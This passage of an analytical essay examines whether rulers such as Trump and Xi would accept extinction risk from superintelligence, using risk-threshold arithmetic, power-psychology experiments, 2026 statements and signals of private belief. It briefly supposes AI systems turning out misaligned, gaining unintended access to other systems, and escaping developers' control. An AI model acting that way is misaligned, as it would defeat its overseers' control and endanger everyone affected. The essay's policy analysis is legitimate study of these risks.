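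The evidence fits Kreps's view better than the more hopeful one. A ruler gives up almost nothing by opening a warning channel, and the United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963 without ending their arms race. Rulers have a further reason to accept the military understanding, because letting AI start wars would mean giving up command of their armed forces, so two leaders who cared only about keeping their own power would sign it as readily as two who feared extinction.

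American policymakers also seem to overstate the danger of slowing down. Bessent says American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, but he also says China is probably many years behind in making its own AI chips. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If both are right, r is small in the near term, and the United States could slow down somewhat without conceding the race. An American president would have less reason to do so if losing to China would be far worse for them than for an ordinary citizen.

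Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December 2026. An agreement that required each to give up something he wanted, such as a limit on the largest training runs with inspectors to check it, would be stronger evidence that shared danger restrains them. Nothing the two governments have announced so far requires this of both leaders.

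## What rulers believe about their own danger

Trump and Xi would accept a burdensome limit on AI only if each thought the danger justified it. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in a June 2025 remark quoted by ControlAI that if the chance of catastrophe were really high, all of humanity would at some point line up to prevent it, which gave the risk a "self-modulating aspect". His argument assumes that the people in charge would recognise the danger in time, but being exposed to a disaster won't make rulers more careful if they think it is impossible.

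### Believing part of the risk

A ruler compares the risk threshold p* with the risk they believe in, which may be smaller than the true risk p. Since nobody knows the real figure, "true" here means the risk that the best available evidence supports. If the ruler believes the risk is only a fraction b of p, they go ahead whenever b × p is below p*, so the highest true risk they will accept is p* / b.

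| Share of the true risk the ruler believes | Ruler with the citizen's stakes (p* = 9.1%) | Ruler with a private payoff of 4 (p* = 33.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.1% | 33.3% |
| Half | 18.2% | 66.7% |
| A fifth | 45.5% | Any risk |
| A tenth | 90.9% | Any risk |

The ruler in the middle column gains only what citizens gain and would die in the same disaster. Yet if that ruler believes the risk is a fifth of its true size, they will accept a true risk of about 45 per cent. A well-informed ruler would need a private payoff of about 7.3 to accept the same risk, nearly twice the payoff in the running example.

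A ruler can underestimate the risk from AI without disputing anything the experts say about the technology. Suppose the ruler agrees with them about how often a superintelligence would turn out to be misaligned, but wrongly expects to catch four out of five misaligned systems in time. The ruler would then estimate the risk at a fifth of its true level.

Errors in the other direction make rulers too cautious. One who believed twice the true risk would refuse anything above 4.5 per cent.

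### Experiments on power and optimism

Some psychologists think power itself makes people underestimate danger. Anderson and Galinsky (2006) tested this in five studies of students, described in a university press release on Newswise. Students with a stronger sense of power were more optimistic about their own futures, including their chances of avoiding gum disease and air turbulence, which no passenger controls. Students in a powerful frame of mind also gave lower estimates of dangers such as floods, fires and heart disease.

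The other three studies looked at choices. Students prompted to think about power preferred a riskier plan for a struggling car company and were more willing to have sex without a condom. In a mock job negotiation, those who felt more powerful gave away more information. Anderson and Galinsky found that these effects came from seeing less risk, not from greater confidence in one's own abilities.

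Fast, Gruenfeld and colleagues (2009), in *Illusory Control*, proposed that power makes people think they control things they don't. In one experiment, participants could win money by predicting the roll of a die. They could roll it themselves or let the experimenter roll it, with the same chance of winning either way. Everyone who had just recalled having power over another person chose to roll, compared with fewer than 70 per cent of the others.

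A larger experiment casts doubt on how much power affects behaviour. In *The problem of demand effects in power studies* (2021), Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues recruited 1,632 people online. Some wrote about a time when they had power, while a comparison group wrote about the previous day. Others were given a little real power, deciding how to share lottery tickets among five people, while their own comparison group only watched.

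All participants then rated their willingness to take risks and played two games for money. In one, each pump of a digital balloon earned a point, but the player lost that balloon's points if it burst. In the other, players chose between a guaranteed sum and a 50% chance of winning $7.

Power raised people's ratings of themselves by 4 per cent but had no significant effect on how they played either game. People with power averaged 0.27 more pumps per balloon, on a base of about 18.6. Even the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is an increase of only about 8 per cent.

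Khademi and colleagues suspect that some participants in earlier studies had worked out what the researchers expected and behaved accordingly. When they gave people a list of possible hypotheses, 39 per cent of those who had done the writing task picked the right one, compared with 20 per cent of those who had dealt with lottery tickets.

Many of the older experiments also have no neutral group. *Low power individuals in social power research* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 399 experiments on power and found that 64 per cent compared powerful people only with powerless ones. A difference between those groups might arise because powerlessness makes people gloomy, in which case it would not show how power affects presidents. This objection does not apply to Anderson and Galinsky's car company study, which included a neutral group.

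Lammers and colleagues defend the writing task. They found that its effects depend on how easily people can remember having power, which could explain why some replications have failed. Khademi's study measured risk-taking rather than estimates of danger, so power might still make people more optimistic without changing how they play a balloon game.

None of these participants had anything like a head of government's power. A student who recalls being a team captain feels powerful for a few minutes, while a president may spend years among people who are reluctant to disagree. Rulers have also usually reached office through gambles that paid off. That experience, which experiments of this kind don't reproduce, could teach them to trust their luck.

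Other differences might make rulers more realistic than students. Rulers have advisers and intelligence agencies, and they are responsible for millions of lives. Anderson and Galinsky found that power had a weaker effect on people who felt responsible. Kennedy had far more power than any student, yet his estimate of the odds of war in 1962 was not optimistic. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that holding office makes rulers underestimate danger.

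### What heads of government said in 2026

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent.

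Reporters asked Donald Trump on 10 September whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied (Business Standard, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*, 2026). He said he was worried about what would happen if the United States did not "win AI", and thought the country was about a year ahead of China.

On 14 September Trump wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In the same post, quoted in Chitwood's *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown* (2026), he added that his administration had already stopped AI companies from doing bad things and had great criminal and regulatory power over them. In another post that week he called fears of an existential crisis a "hoax", according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026).

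The first and last statements deny the danger, while the post of 14 September accepts that AI companies might do harm and relies on the president to stop them. Even if Trump changed his mind about extinction, he could still discount most of the risk because he trusted himself to control it.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its main elements as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the companies agreed to guard against their systems gaining unintended access to other systems, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports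 that the White House was considering making the commitments binding.

In 15 days, Trump went from rejecting every guardrail but himself to endorsing outside audits. But the accord did not require anyone to slow down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A president who thought extinction impossible could sign it to reassure voters or prevent hacking.

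Xi sounds more cautious in public. He called in late September for AI to stay under human control. But in the week of Trump's posts, China's foreign ministry also dismissed fears of an existential crisis and complained of "fear-mongering", according to TechSpot. The two statements are compatible if Chinese leaders think AI needs firm control and believe such control is achievable.

As Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak went further than either man. In a speech on 26 October 2023, he said that humanity could lose control of AI completely in the most unlikely but extreme cases, though he also told people not to lose sleep over it.

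### What citizens believe

American polls suggest that many citizens take the danger seriously, but the answers depend heavily on the question. Roussel and colleagues cite two polls from 2023. In a YouGov poll, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction. In a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 4,415 adults that May, 61 per cent thought AI posed risks to humanity. The second question is broader, because someone worried only about unemployment or fake news could also have agreed with it.

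Neither poll asked for a probability. A person who is "somewhat concerned" might put the risk at 1 per cent or 30 per cent, so the answers cannot be compared directly with a risk threshold. Both polls also predate Coxon's resignation and the rapid progress in AI since 2023, so concern may have grown.

Trump's view of the size of the risk may be closer to the public's than to the researchers'. Most of YouGov's respondents did not say they were concerned about extinction. He differs more clearly from the public on policy. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, 64 per cent opposed developing superintelligence before it is demonstrably safe, and so wanted the kind of delay that Trump rejects.

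People can favour delay without thinking extinction is likely. Axios notes that Americans were already turning against AI because of jobs, power bills and data centres. In the threshold formula, citizens who expect little benefit have a low g and should refuse even a small risk.

It matters whether a ruler disagrees with citizens about the size of the risk or about what to do. Suppose the evidence supports a 15 per cent risk. A ruler who has the same stakes as citizens but estimates the risk at 3 per cent goes ahead. So does a ruler who correctly estimates it at 15 per cent but has a private payoff of 4. A convincing demonstration of the danger would stop the first ruler but not the second, who already believes in the danger and thinks the payoff is worth the risk.

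If we take their public statements at face value, Trump belongs at least partly in the first group. Xi fits the second better, because he speaks of keeping AI under control while China continues to build it.

### Looking for private belief

Both leaders have reasons to say things they don't believe. A president who admitted that AI might kill everyone would alarm investors and find it harder to defend the data centres he was promoting. He might also look keener than China to make a deal. In September 2026, Trump also faced congressional elections in less than two months. TechSpot reports that two Republican candidates who usually support him, Vivek Ramaswamy in Ohio and Mike Rogers in Michigan, had broken with him and backed a halt to data centre construction in their states.

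Xi gives up nothing by calling for human control. Doing so makes China look responsible and may encourage its rival to slow down. It also fits his government's desire for control in all other areas.

A ruler's statement is weak evidence of what he believes if he would probably have made it even if he believed the opposite. Suppose there is an even chance that a president privately fears extinction, and that he would publicly deny it 60 per cent of the time if he were afraid and 90 per cent of the time if he were not. A denial would lower the chance that he is afraid only to 40 per cent. Now suppose he would halt a valuable project 30 per cent of the time if he were afraid and 3 per cent of the time if he were not. A halt would raise the chance that he is afraid to 91 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why giving up something valuable is better evidence of a ruler's beliefs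 than a public statement.

Private records can also reveal what rulers fear. In 1983, Ronald Reagan publicly called the Soviet Union an evil empire. That October he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Historians could read the diary only later, and a ruler's present fears about AI may stay hidden for as long.

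David Sacks, an investor who later became Trump's adviser on AI, described artificial general intelligence in November 2023 as "a potential successor species", according to ControlAI. This suggests that at least one person close to Trump had considered that AI might replace humans, but it does not show whether he still thought so after taking office or what he told the president.

Knowing what briefings rulers have had would help show what they believe about the danger. A ruler who asks for a detailed briefing on how people could lose control of AI, and calls the experts back with further questions, probably thinks the danger could be real. One who has never had such a briefing may not have formed a considered belief. Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was arranging one for senators, but a president's briefings are usually secret.

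Spending is more visible. Jones calculates that even a 1 per cent risk of extinction would justify spending about a sixth of national income on safety each year. A government that spends a tiny fraction of that must think either that the risk is much smaller or that more money would do little to reduce it. The safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up from 2023 are somewhat better evidence of concern than the speeches of the time. But they cost so little by government standards that even a sceptical ruler might have paid for them as a precaution.

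Personal precautions are harder to interpret. A ruler who stocked a bunker might expect a cyberattack, pandemic or war that some people would survive. Someone who expected extinction would have no reason to stock one, as Altman suggested when asked about his own shelter, so rulers who seem unprepared may be either unworried or resigned.

A change of policy after an incident would be the most informative of these signs, as it was when Magufuli began recommending masks within days of his chief secretary's death. The ruler would have to give something up by making the change. If a president halted the country's leading AI project after a system escaped its developers' control, and kept the project halted while China continued, the decision would be hard to explain unless the president was afraid.

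### Doubt as a reading of the evidence

A ruler who puts the risk far below Hubinger's figure may have judged the evidence differently. Experts disagree widely, and none can calculate the risk from past cases. Axios reports that Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI causing extinction, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. According to ControlAI, when Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, was asked in 2011 how likely extinction was soon after AI matched humans, he said he didn't know: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

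Surveyed researchers also disagree about the danger. Roussel and colleagues report that between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on the scale of extinction or permanent loss of control. About half or more put it lower. The median forecast for extinction was about 5 per cent, which is below the citizen's threshold of 9.1 per cent, so a ruler who accepted it could reasonably go ahead even with no private payoff.

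A ruler who is unsure which experts are right should weight each estimate by how likely it is to be correct, rather than act on the most reassuring one. Suppose a ruler thinks it equally likely that the sceptics are right and the risk is 1 per cent, or that the worried researchers are right and it is 20 per cent. The average is 10.5 per cent, so the ruler should refuse to go ahead. To go ahead at the citizen's threshold, the ruler would need to be at least 57 per cent sure that the sceptics are right. That view is defensible, but the evidence does not support the near-certainty needed to have no concern at all.

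A ruler should also be as sceptical of convenient forecasts as of inconvenient ones. Trump dismissed the danger of extinction but treated losing to China as a serious threat, although both depend on predictions about technology that does not yet exist. He may have good reasons for trusting one prediction more, but the one he accepted also favours building faster, as one would expect if his wishes were influencing his beliefs.

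A ruler may reasonably doubt the danger because superintelligence seems far away, but that reason no longer applies when the ruler must decide whether to launch one. Suppose a ruler sees a 30 per cent chance that someone will launch a superintelligence within ten years and a 20 per cent chance that it would kill everyone if launched. The risk for the decade is then 6 per cent, which may seem tolerable. Once engineers have built the system and are waiting for permission to launch it, the relevant risk is 20 per cent.
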